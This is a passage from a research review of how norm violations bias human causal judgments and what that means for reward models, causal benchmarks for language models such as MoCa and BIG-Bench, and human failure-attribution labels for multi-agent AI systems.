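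Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't work out the right model of a human from behavior alone. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward the person cares about and $p$ is a *planner* that turns rewards into behavior, including any biases. Any reward is compatible with any behavior, because we can always define a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is.

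Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. A perfectly rational person who wants $R$ behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite, and the second description is barely more complicated than the first. Another simple description is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any description we would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to include the details of human bias. They conclude that a learner can't rely on observation alone and also needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short of rationality.

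The penalties in the pen example have the same ambiguity. The raters may care only about the shortage but misjudge the professor's part in it, or they may penalize everyone involved 3.6 for the shortage and the professor another 6 for breaking the rule. Both explanations give a penalty of 9.6 for the professor and 3.6 for anyone else involved. Their penalties differ when the professor takes a pen and no shortage follows, so data from such mornings would help to tell them apart. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, though, no amount of behavioral data can show whether a penalty for rule-breaking alone is a value to respect or a bias to correct.

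Their result is less of a problem for a world model than for a reward model, because a developer can check causal structure without interpreting anyone's behavior. If someone leaves a pen on the desk and the receptionist can then take her message, this shows that the message depended on the pen. Developers have no similar test for what raters really value.

### Small errors and large ones

No model of human behavior will be perfect, so we need to know how much a small error affects the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic answer is that when actions are continuous, a person could behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still lead it to a badly wrong reward. But their proof relies on a constructed person whose behavior is odd at precisely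 the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

The optimistic answer applies when the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. The expected error in the inferred reward then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$. The constant $c$ is larger when the fit worsens faster as the parameters move away from their best values. Improving the model of the human therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

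Hong and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of people who are shortsighted or overestimate their control. They also tested it with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the assumed model moved closer to how they played.

This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to causal labels. The proof assumes that enough data would reveal the true reward, and the pen ratings show how that assumption can fail. The norm effect is also a large error, since the learner predicts an even split and the actual split is 87% to 13%. And an experiment in which ten people steered a spacecraft provides little evidence about how annotators assign blame.

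Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational people and inferred their rewards, sometimes with the right model of the irrationality and sometimes by assuming the people were Boltzmann-rational. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality harmed the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. With the right model, the learner sometimes learned more about the reward from an irrational person than it would have from a perfectly rational one. By analogy, norm-dependent labels might be quite informative to a learner that models the norm effect.

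Later theory is more cautious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which errors the standard models of behavior can tolerate, and they think eliminating such errors completely will never be realistic. They also describe work by Freedman and colleagues showing that being wrong about which options a person considered can be catastrophic. An annotator who looks only at steps that broke a rule would create this problem, because the learner would take the annotator's silence about the other steps as evidence that they were harmless.

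*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to act. It obtains general guarantees if the person is Boltzmann-rational. It doesn't obtain them if the learner assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good as the best ones over time, because such a person may reveal too little about the options they don't choose. Similarly, annotators who mark only one step reveal little about how they would compare the rest.

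### Correcting the world model with outcomes

A developer worried about the 64% prediction can show the model more mornings. Suppose the model gives the label as much weight as ten observed mornings, and is then trained on mornings when the assistant left the pen and there was no shortage. Its prediction falls to 32% after 10 such mornings and to 6.4% after 90. A few bad labels should therefore do little lasting damage where the model's recordings cover the question.

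If assistants always take pens, the learner has no data from mornings when one doesn't, and the label is its only evidence about what would happen then. Training can make this worse. The policy in the penalty example takes a pen every time it acts as the assistant, so it never produces the data that would show its mistake. To get that data, the developer would have to make it leave the pen now and then.

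Better predictions also don't repair the reward model. A policy with a world model that correctly predicts a shortage will still take the pen if the reward model's penalty is only 3.6. The developer could drop the ratings and set the penalty by multiplying the harm of a shortage by how much the act is predicted to raise its probability. That works for pens and broken programs, where a developer can measure the outcome, but it's much harder for an essay that might mislead its readers.

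Errors can also pass from the world model to the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a learner that can't see the full state of the world and has to estimate it with an imperfect model. Part of the resulting error in the reward comes from the limited number of comparisons, and part comes from the imperfect model. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first part. A developer who trained both the world model and the reward model on the same causal labels could therefore introduce the norm effect twice.

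### Modeling the annotator

The alternative is to keep the labels but model how an annotator arrives at them from both the causal structure and the norms. The learner would then infer the structure from the labels, rather than treat them as measurements of it. In the pen case this is easy if the learner knows the rule. Because the professor broke the rule, his higher rating points to the conjunctive structure, and the learner can correctly conclude that stopping either person would have prevented the shortage.

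Several annotators would make the inference much safer. At the rates Kirfel and colleagues found, about 17 of 20 people would name the abnormal factor if both factors were needed, and about 7 of 20 if either was enough. This works only if the annotators know the causal structure themselves. If they are guessing it from a long log, the learner can recover only their guesses.

The learner also needs some cases where the developer already knows the answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves a related problem in ordinary preference learning. Its reward model estimates both how good a response is and how much opinions of it vary, but comparisons alone can't identify both, because doubling every score and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper makes both identifiable by adding two "anchor" labels for each response, which record whether it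 is better than each of two fixed standards. For causal labels, the anchors could be failures that the developer has rerun with one step changed. The developer would then know the causal structure and could learn from the labels how strongly annotators respond to norms.

In the second experiment by Kirfel and colleagues, 80 of the 143 participants chose the abnormal factor in the conjunctive scene and the normal one in the disjunctive scene, but 44 chose the abnormal factor both times. If someone always chooses the abnormal factor, a learner can't tell from their label whether the scene was conjunctive or disjunctive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of reward models, warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the learned reward. A common remedy gives each annotator a single score for how reliably they choose the better option.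 One score wouldn't be enough here, because two careful annotators may disagree about which act was wrong.

Choosing a model of the annotators is also difficult. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, offer a formal theory in which norm effects emerge from how people use explanations to communicate. This is a promising starting point because annotators are communicating too. Nam, Hughes and colleagues, in *Show and tell*, study how people combine explanations with observations to learn a causal structure, which is what the learner would have to do. But in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to both work out what had happened and explain it, as annotators reading logs do, and the explanations they preferred differed from the predictions in important ways.

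A wrong annotator model can produce confident mistakes. Suppose annotators always name the rule-breaker, but the learner assumes they name the rule-follower in disjunctive failures, where either act was enough. The learner will then mistake every disjunctive failure for a conjunctive one and infer that stopping the professor would have prevented the problem, when it would have made no difference. Rerunning a few disjunctive failures would expose this error, but a developer who checked only conjunctive ones would miss it.

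## Language models tested on the psychologists' stories

Most of the psychologists' experiments consist of a short text and a question, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. The results show how a finished model answers but not where it learned those answers. It could have picked up the norm effect from ordinary writing, human feedback, or the published papers that contain the stories. Most of the models tested are also old. The stories have had a more lasting influence on how developers grade models, because several benchmarks now treat the norm-dependent answer as correct.

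### How MoCa measures the effect of a norm

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the largest collection, with 144 causal stories transcribed from 20 papers. In one, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it, and Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to. The horse breaks under their combined weight. The question is whether Billy caused it to break.

For each story, 25 crowd workers in the United States and Britain answered yes or no. Nie and colleagues counted a story as a "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, as a "no" if fewer than 40% did, and as ambiguous otherwise. This gave 48 yes stories, 50 no stories and 46 ambiguous ones, so about a third of the stories had no clear answer.

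Two experts then marked which of six factors were present in each story. These were the causal structure, the kind of norm, whether the event was normal, whether the agent knew what they were doing, whether they acted or failed to act, and when the event happened. To estimate the effect of a factor, Nie and colleagues compared two averages. For abnormality, the calculation is

$$\Delta = \bar{Y}_{\text{abnormal}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{normal}}$$

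where $\bar{Y}$ is the average share of "yes" answers across the stories of each type. For people, $\Delta$ was about 0.25. They said yes about 25 percentage points more often when the event in question was abnormal. The same formula works for a model if we replace the share of people who said yes with the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

This method, called the *average marginal component effect*, comes from surveys where a computer assigns every factor at random. Nobody assigned the factors in these stories at random, so one factor's effect can be mistaken for another's. Suppose people say yes to 70% of questions about actions and 40% of questions about omissions, and norms don't affect their answers. If 80% of the abnormal stories are about actions but only 40% of the normal ones are, the averages will be 64% and 52%. The formula would give a 12-point effect of abnormality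 when the true effect is zero.

Nie and colleagues argue that the factors should be close to random because the source papers studied different things, but they acknowledge that their choice of stories may have biased the estimates. They also tried to pick pairs of stories where the original experiment had found a significant difference, so 25 points probably overestimates how much norms matter in a typical story. Comparisons between people and models are safer because both answered the same questions, though a model that reacts unusually to omissions could still seem to react unusually to norms.

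### What the 2023 models did

No model matched people closely. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 43.1% of the causal stories, with a margin of error of about 6 points. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 agreed on 41.3%, and several small models on around a third. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 35%.

A model can share a general tendency with people and still disagree with them about many stories, so Nie and colleagues also estimated how each factor affected each model's judgments. The smallest models showed no tendency to pick abnormal events as causes, while text-davinci-003 showed a stronger tendency than people or any other model. The psychologists' norm effect was therefore already present, and exaggerated, in a commercial language model by 2023.

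Nie and colleagues suggest that the small models couldn't do the reasoning, which requires finding the norm in the story and then working out which event violated it. Their other results, from asking models to label the factors in short excerpts, partly support this. GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version, curie, labelled normality correctly 68% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. The larger text-davinci-002 was correct 80% of the time, and it distinguished statistical from prescriptive norms with 97% accuracy. Yet it agreed with people's causal judgments on only 38% of the stories. Recognizing a norm is evidently much easier than predicting how it will affect people's answers, although the excerpts made recognition easier because a human had already found the relevant sentence.

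Misreading the story explains some of the models' disagreements with people, but not all. Nie and colleagues asked four models to each explain ten of their mistaken causal answers. Curie got the facts wrong in eight of its ten explanations, and GPT-4 in none. GPT-4 apparently read those stories correctly but gave different causal judgments from most people.

The most interesting comparison for reward models is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI made the second from the first by adding reinforcement learning with reward models, so the pair comes close to a before-and-after test. Agreement with people on the causal stories rose from 37.8% to 41.3%, which is well within the margin of error. The tendency to name abnormal events as causes also grew. People and text-davinci-002 answered yes more often in stories about prescriptive norms, while text-davinci-003 did so more often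 in stories about statistical norms.

If human raters had simply passed their moral norms on to the model, we would expect the opposite. But this is one pair of models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Models trained on human feedback also differed from one another. ChatGPT leaned toward statistical norms, as text-davinci-003 did, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 leaned toward prescriptive norms, as people did.

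The result about kinds of norm has a further problem. The formula compares all the stories about prescriptive norms with all the stories about statistical norms, including those where the event was normal. It therefore measures whether a model answers yes more often when a story contains a moral rule or an instruction. To find out whether breaking a rule matters more than doing something unusual, we would need to compare the gap in yes answers between abnormal and normal events across the two kinds of story. A model could have a large gap for prescriptive norms and still answer yes more often in the statistical stories overall.

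### From agreement to accuracy

Nie and colleagues reported "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because they didn't want to imply that a model should always agree with people. They also warned that a high score would not show that a model shared human values. Other benchmarks built on similar material have been less careful.

An earlier version of the stories went into BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks that several hundred researchers assembled to find the limits of language models. BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 selection of its difficult tasks, contains 187 yes-or-no questions on causal judgment. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) print one of them, Hitchcock and Knobe's story about the two wires and the battery, in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*. It begins, "How would a typical person answer each of the following questions about causation?", and ends with the question of whether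 the black wire caused the short circuit.

In the original experiment, people tended to disagree that the black wire caused the short circuit, so the correct answer in a key based on their judgments is "no". But the machine would not have short-circuited if the black wire had stayed off the battery, so a model that considers only this dependence would answer "yes" and be marked wrong. "No" is a fair answer because the opening question asks about typical people. If a developer dropped that question and trained a model on the rest, the same "no" would mean that the black wire was not a cause.

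*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard after the best models had scored above 90% on them. The new causal task has 200 questions. For 142 of them, taken from MoCa, the model has to predict what most people would say, with "ambiguous" as the option for a roughly even split. The other 58 are about whether something was a necessary or a sufficient cause, which depends only on the causal structure.

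The third option is an improvement, because a yes-or-no answer key can't show disagreement. In one story, Billy and Suzy both arrive at 9 am as instructed and set off a motion detector that either of them would have set off alone. Of the 25 people asked, 15 said that Billy caused it to go off and 10 said he didn't. Kazemi and colleagues changed the label from "yes" to "ambiguous". But 25 answers is a small sample for assigning these labels. If 60% of the population would say yes, there is about a 42% chance that at least 16 of 25 people will, and the label would then be "yes".

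Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45% of the 142 questions right, when guessing would have got 33%. Its errors were very uneven:

| Correct answer | Questions | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 10 | 79% |
| No | 49 | 24 | 51% |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 44 | 2% |

The model almost never predicted a split correctly, which accounts for more than half its errors. It also answered yes too often. Kazemi and colleagues note that it sometimes failed to take norms into account. A model that used only the causal structure would make this kind of error, since it would answer yes about the assistant, the black wire and every other permitted act that the outcome needed. But they don't report how many of the 24 errors on "no" questions involved norms, so we can't tell how many of them this failure explains.

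Kazemi and colleagues' main example is the version of the Alice and Zoe story in which the double login deletes emails that contain viruses and only Zoe is breaking the rule. Gemini answered that Alice caused the deletion, on the grounds that it needed both logins. They object that people tend to say Zoe caused it and Alice didn't. But their table for this example lists "yes", Gemini's answer, as correct, so either the objection or the table is wrong. Kominsky and colleagues' results suggest that the mistake is in the table, because the rule-follower in their version of the story got a low causal rating. If the table is right, Gemini predicted the majority's answer correctly and the example shows no failure.

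Either way, the criticism is fair only if Gemini's answer is judged as a prediction. The instructions asked what most people would say, and Gemini appears to have answered a different question, though its reasoning about the logins was sound. In the motion detector story, its answer of "ambiguous" was marked correct, but it gave that answer because the detector would have gone off without Billy, not because it expected people to disagree.

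Gemini was also not especially good at causal structure. It got 71% of the questions about necessary and sufficient causes right, when guessing would have got 50%. In one question, a neighbor doesn't water some flowers in hot weather, and they die. Gemini answered that they would probably have died anyway, although in the question watering would have saved them. So a model's wrong answer on the main 142 questions may come from an error about causal structure rather than from ignoring the norm.

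The benchmark combines both kinds of question into a single score for "causal understanding". A model can raise this score by learning which steps an outcome depended on, or by learning to discount steps that were permitted. A developer can't tell from the score alone which of these the model has learned.

Models that reason at length before answering gained almost nothing on this task. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54%. On a task about counting objects, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini scored 90%. Kazemi and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of "softer" reasoning. The answer key may also be part of the explanation, because if a label depends on which 25 people happened to answer, a model can't recover it by thinking about the story. Thinking longer about which events depended on which could even lead a model away from the majority's answer.

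### Prompts that spell out the norm effect

When an answer key rewards the norm effect, it makes sense to describe that effect in the prompt. *SCULPT* (Kumar, Venkata and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for improving long prompts and tests it on several tasks, including the causal questions from BIG-Bench Hard. A language model wrote the starting prompt from the task's documentation. That prompt already instructs the answering model to consider whether an event violated a norm, whether someone acted intentionally, and whether morality makes a cause seem stronger. It also includes a hint about the answer key that is unrelated to causation, which is that the correct answers divide almost evenly between yes and no.

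The method then uses the answer key to revise the prompt. It compares the model's wrong answers with the correct ones, suggests what in the prompt misled the model, and edits that part. It keeps the versions that score best on separate questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 71.1 to 75.9 on a measure that gives equal weight to the yes and no questions.

This increase doesn't show how much the norm instructions helped, because the prompt already included them before tuning. Kumar and colleagues also generated a prompt from example questions and answers, without using the documentation. It scored 72.2 before tuning and 76.1 afterwards, about the same as the prompt based on the documentation. Perhaps the examples led to similar instructions about norms, or perhaps GPT-4o responded to norms without being told to. A prompt that forbade the use of norms would have been a more informative comparison.

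More recent prompts are more explicit. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) have small models examine a problem from several perspectives and merge the results before answering. In their prompts for the causal questions in BIG-Bench Hard, they tell the model that a typical person doesn't count every necessary factor as a cause and that "being necessary is not enough on its own". The "decisive test" they give it is whether the factor was abnormal, unexpected, prohibited or a deliberate choice that intervened, as opposed to normal, expected, permitted or shared equally among several people.

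This is close to a summary of the experimental literature, and it gives the usual answer for the pen case, but it leaves out the exceptions. The prompts also include the rule that people call a factor a cause only if it was necessary. In the motion detector story where one person was enough, Billy's arrival was neither necessary nor abnormal, so the test gives a clear "no", but 15 of the 25 people who judged that story said yes.

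Sarhan and colleagues compare their system with direct answering, where the model sees the original story and a short instruction to answer as a typical person would. The direct version doesn't include the test about abnormal and prohibited acts, so if the full system does better on these questions, the reason could be either reflecting from several perspectives or just being given the psychologists' findings. They acknowledge that the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning's structure from that of the extra model calls.

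AC-Reason, a 2025 system now called HCR-Reasoner, instead builds the norm effect into a procedure. A language model estimates how necessary, sufficient and normal each event was, and a fixed algorithm turns the estimates into an answer. A developer who wants only the causal structure can therefore use the necessity estimates and ignore normality, which is harder with a prompt that combines these factors.

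All of these techniques change what a model does on one task without changing its parameters, so they don't show that the model has absorbed a norm. But they matter if someone uses the resulting answers as labels for another model. For example, a developer might copy one of these prompts because it scored well on a "causal judgment" benchmark, then use it to label failures in agents' logs. The developer would then be instructing the labeler to overlook permitted steps.

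### Whether models train on the questions

According to the MoCa data sheet, the whole dataset should be used only for testing, although its license allows almost any reuse. The BIG-Bench tasks carry a warning against including them in training data. Pawitan and Holmes point out that it is hard to know whether developers have heeded this warning. They also say they can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen the question before.

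No developer appears to have announced training a model on these questions as causal labels. The clearest documented use of the answers for fitting is to adjust prompts. Kumar and colleagues used part of the BIG-Bench Hard questions to revise their prompts, and Nie and colleagues used five stories in an automatic search for better prompts, which did not improve agreement on the causal questions.

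A benchmark can also influence models without entering their training data. If a company chooses between two versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, it will slightly favor the version that reproduces the norm effect. This influence is probably weak, because the causal task is one of 23 in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and only 142 of the task's 200 questions concern causal selection.

Accidental exposure is more likely. The source papers appeared between 1976 and 2021, and many are widely available, often with the story and people's answers on the same page. Philosophers have retold the pen case many times. A model that names the professor as the cause may therefore be reproducing Knobe and Fraser's result from its training data. The same model could still show no norm effect when given an unfamiliar log, even if it reproduced the published result perfectly.

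New stories would help to separate recall from a general tendency. Of the 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, 28 already use new scenarios, which move older puzzles into a chemistry laboratory and replace the original people and objects with reagents and crystals. The 142 questions about causal judgment have no equivalent, but some would be easy to write. For example, the pens could become a limited amount of memory shared by two programs, only one of which has permission to use it. A good test would also include each story without the rule, because otherwise a model that blames the same program with or without the rule would appear to respond to the norm.

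### Responsibility and fault

Several newer studies test related judgments. Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied how models assign responsibility to team members. Dettki and colleagues (2026) gave causal reasoning problems to more than 20 models and found that the models reason more by rule than people do. In a 2026 study set in healthcare, models assigned responsibility but tended not to assign fault.

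The healthcare result is relevant to the dispute about why people show the norm effect. Samland and Waldmann argue that people who name the professor as the cause are really saying whom they hold accountable. If models separate responsibility from fault more sharply than people do, they might also separate cause from fault, and so show a smaller norm effect. But a model trained to be cautious about accusing people could refuse to say that a nurse was at fault and still name the nurse's mistake as the cause. To find out, a study would have to ask about responsibility, fault and cause in the same cases.

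A preference for rules could also affect causal selection in either direction. A model might apply a rule about causation strictly and rate two equally necessary acts as equally causal. Or it might give more weight to the rule in the story and rate the person who broke it as more of a cause. We can't tell which would happen in the pen case from a result about causal reasoning in general.

### Predicting people's answer and giving one's own

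The tests set models different tasks. Nie and colleagues asked models the same question people had answered, whether Billy caused the horse to break. In BIG-Bench Hard, the model has to say how a typical person would answer, and in its successor it has to predict the majority's answer. Someone who thinks that both wires caused the short circuit can, without contradiction, answer "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the others.

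The ability to predict the norm effect is harmless, and a good world model should have it. The problem arises when the norm changes the scores of a reward model that should be measuring what each action contributed.

Asking a model to play different people had little effect on its causal answers. Nie and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 descriptions of 25 people, such as a liberal activist or a Republican who was fed up with the party. Across these descriptions, the model's agreement with human answers ranged only from 37% to 43% on the causal questions, compared with about 19% to 37% on moral dilemmas. Its causal answers may therefore reflect a fairly general tendency rather than imitation of a particular person. Another possibility is that the descriptions were irrelevant to the causal questions, since political views have no obvious bearing on, for example, whether a child broke a merry-go-round.

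Other evidence makes it doubtful that models of that period had stable answers to these questions. Pawitan and Holmes gave three models the 187 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, then asked them to "think again carefully". GPT-4o changed 17% of its answers, GPT-4-turbo changed 61%, and Mistral Large 2 changed 87%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 45%, worse than guessing.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Mistral kept 98% of its answers when Pawitan and Holmes first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always asked models to double-check. The model had presumably learned to treat a bare request to think again as a sign that its answer was wrong. Anyone who measures the norm effect in a model should therefore try several wordings, because the difference between two versions of a story could easily be smaller than the difference between two ways of asking.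 The three models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

A tester could separate the possibilities by asking a model three questions about each story, in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't affect the next. In the pen case, the tester would ask whether the assistant caused the problem, whether most people would say so, and whether there would have been a problem if the assistant had left the pen on the desk. The tester would then repeat the questions with the rule removed from the story.

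If the rule changes only the second answer, the model can predict the norm effect without showing it. If it changes the first answer as well, the model uses the word "cause" as people do, and a developer can work around this by asking about dependence instead. If it changes the third answer, the model is wrong about what would have happened, and rewording the question won't fix that. None of the benchmarks described here asks a model all three questions about the same story. They score the answer about people's judgment, so a model can do well on them even if it would wrongly deny that the assistant's pen would have been enough to take the message.

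## Human failure labels in the training of AI agents

Developers ask for causal judgments most directly when an AI agent fails at a task and someone has to mark the step that went wrong. They collect these labels to improve the agent, so the labels are closer to training than answers about receptionists and motion detectors are. Since 2025, several research groups have published datasets of such labels, along with their instructions to annotators. Some of those instructions define the label by a norm, so it depends on that norm however the annotators themselves tend to judge cause.

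### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems in which language-model agents work together to answer questions, often by searching the web. Each failure has one label for the responsible agent and one for the step.

The definition behind the labels is counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with that mistake corrected. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

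$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

so correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the label goes to the earliest.

This looks like a pure test of what depended on what, but it applies only to mistakes. Take the planning agent's vague but permitted instruction and the coding agent's skipped test, where fixing either would have saved the program. If the vague instruction isn't a mistake, the definition never tests it, and the label goes to the skipped test. Now add a rule that instructions must be detailed. The vague instruction becomes a mistake, correcting it would have prevented the failure, and it came first, so the label moves to the planning agent. The rule has changed the label completely, although both agents did the same things in both cases. (An annotator might of course call the vague instruction a mistake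 without any such rule, simply because it turned out badly.)

The definition also works poorly when either of two mistakes was enough to cause failure. Zhang and colleagues keep everything before the corrected step and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Correcting the first mistake therefore corrects the second too, and the first counts as decisive even though fixing it alone would not have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition so that the system itself runs again from the corrected step. The second mistake could then happen again, in which case the first wouldn't be decisive.

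The annotators had to apply this by reading the logs. Three experts in AI agents divided the logs among themselves and named an agent, a step and a reason for each one. They marked every label as certain or uncertain, and each annotator was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's work. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per log.

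Their written guidelines differ from the formal definition. The guidelines tell annotators to choose the agent that "should be directly responsible" and to "allow for some subjectivity". Annotators should choose an agent that made mistakes over one that only took redundant steps. If several agents made mistakes, annotators should choose the one whose mistake was most serious, even if it wasn't the earliest. They should still choose an agent if none made an obvious mistake.

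These questions are about responsibility, and Samland and Waldmann think people interpret questions about cause in much the same way. So if norms affected the Who&When labels, that wouldn't mean the annotators had misunderstood their task. It would be a problem only for a developer who assumed the labels followed the formal definition.

### Disagreement between experts

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define failure labels differently. They label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, meaning that every feasible way of continuing from there would have failed. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, was released in April 2026 and has 220 failed runs from three agent systems.

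They illustrate this with an agent that makes up a fact and a verifier that is supposed to catch such errors but misses this one. They blame the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until it missed the error. Under the Who&When definition, the label would go to the made-up fact, which came first. So an attribution method that labels such a run correctly on one benchmark would be wrong on the other.

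As in the gunpowder case, Carter v. Towne, one party's failure to do its duty removes the label from someone else. The duty does matter causally, since an agent told to check facts is more likely to catch a false claim. But a developer who trained only on this label would correct the verifier and let the other agent keep making things up.

Three annotators with experience of building such systems labeled the runs. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement before any discussion with Krippendorff's alpha,

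$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They report 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, and describe the first as substantial agreement. Klaus Krippendorff's own rule of thumb is stricter. He recommends 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones, which the step labels just miss. It is also unclear how many runs these figures cover. The annotation protocol divides the runs evenly among the annotators, but measuring agreement requires at least some runs that several people labeled independently.

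Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, think it is a mistake to search for one correct label. For their benchmark MP-Bench, they hired three experts through the freelancing site Upwork after interviews and trial annotations. The experts worked independently on 289 logs. They marked whether each step had induced the failure, gave their reasons, and described what the agent should ideally have done. They disagreed about which step had induced the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

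This happens, according to In and colleagues, because the experts have different ideas of a correct procedure. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so blames the step where they started with code. Another thinks starting with code is fine and blames a different step. Both analysts read the same log, so their disagreement comes from what they think the agents ought to have done.

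This is the closest these datasets come to showing a norm effect in failure labels. It doesn't isolate that effect, because the two analysts may also disagree about the facts. Someone who thinks the agents should have searched the web first probably also thinks that searching would have worked.

The 60% and the two alphas can't be compared directly, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and the 60% figure does not. The MP-Bench experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, which gave them more ways to differ than annotators who had to name one. The larger difference is that Who&When and TraceElephant removed disagreement from their final labels through discussion, while MP-Bench kept it by ranking steps according to how many experts marked them. A model trained on the final labels from Who&When or TraceElephant would therefore treat a contested case like an obvious one.

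In and colleagues recommend fixing the steps that all three experts marked first. That makes sense if the experts agree because a step mattered most, but they can also agree because they share a norm. In the experiment by Kirfel and colleagues where both factors were needed, 87% of people named the abnormal one. At that rate, three independent annotators would all name it about 66% of the time ($0.87^3$), although the other factor contributed just as much.

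Annotators also need to know what each agent was told. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the recorded outputs alone. The missing information could affect how norms influence the labels, as well as how accurate the labels are. Kirfel and Phillips found that breaking a norm changed people's judgments much less when the person did so unknowingly, and an annotator who can't see an agent's instructions can't tell whether the agent had been given the rule.

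### Learning to score steps

These labels can train a model that scores the steps of new logs. ReCast, the system from Jin and colleagues, does this with the internal activations of a language model that reads the log. Their training set has 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. Each failed run has one "root-cause" step $t^*$, and part of the training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\alpha_{t^*}}}{\sum_t e^{\alpha_t}}$$

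where $\alpha_t$ is the score of step $t$. This raises the score of the labeled step relative to every other step in the run.

Jin and colleagues state that the unlabeled steps may contain errors. The formula can't account for this, because it lowers the relative score of an unlabeled step in the same way whether that step was irrelevant or contributed as much to the failure as the labeled one. If the labels in cases like the vague instruction and the skipped test always name the skipped test, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

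ReCast also contains something close to a statistical norm. From each step's activations, it subtracts the average over all steps in successful runs, so part of the scorer's input measures how far the step departs from that average. Training determines how the scorer uses this information, but the subtraction makes it easy for the scorer to blame unusual steps, even though an unusual step may be a clever solution to an unusual problem.

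On four benchmarks, ReCast identifies the labeled step more often than any earlier method Jin and colleagues tested. On the two parts of Who&When, it beats the best earlier method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points. These are gains in predicting the label, so if the labels mark rule-breaking steps more often than permitted steps that mattered equally, a scorer can improve by learning the same bias.

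A related kind of label marks the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Experts provided these labels for ProcessBench, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical solutions. Diao and colleagues explain that later steps may be valid but build on a false premise, so marking them all as errors would be misleading.

Mathematics leaves less room for disagreement about norms, since experts can usually agree on whether a step follows. Labeling the first error also prevents annotators from favoring the latest event, as people did in Reuter and colleagues' computer story. But the label covers only errors, so there is nothing to label when a student chooses a hopeless method and carries it out correctly until time runs out, even though another method would have solved the problem.

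### How ECHO assigns penalties

ECHO, which Diao and colleagues released in October 2026, uses judgments of responsibility to train the agent itself. A language model makes most of the judgments, and people check samples of them. The method adds penalties and credits for individual actions to the usual reward for finishing the task.

In their main example, a user wants item A and insists on paying by gift card. The agent selects item B by mistake (step 1) and checks whether B is in stock (step 2). It then learns that B is the wrong item but carries on with it (step 3). Later it switches back to A (step 4) and pays by credit card (step 5). ECHO distinguishes four kinds of event:

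| Event | Meaning | Steps | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
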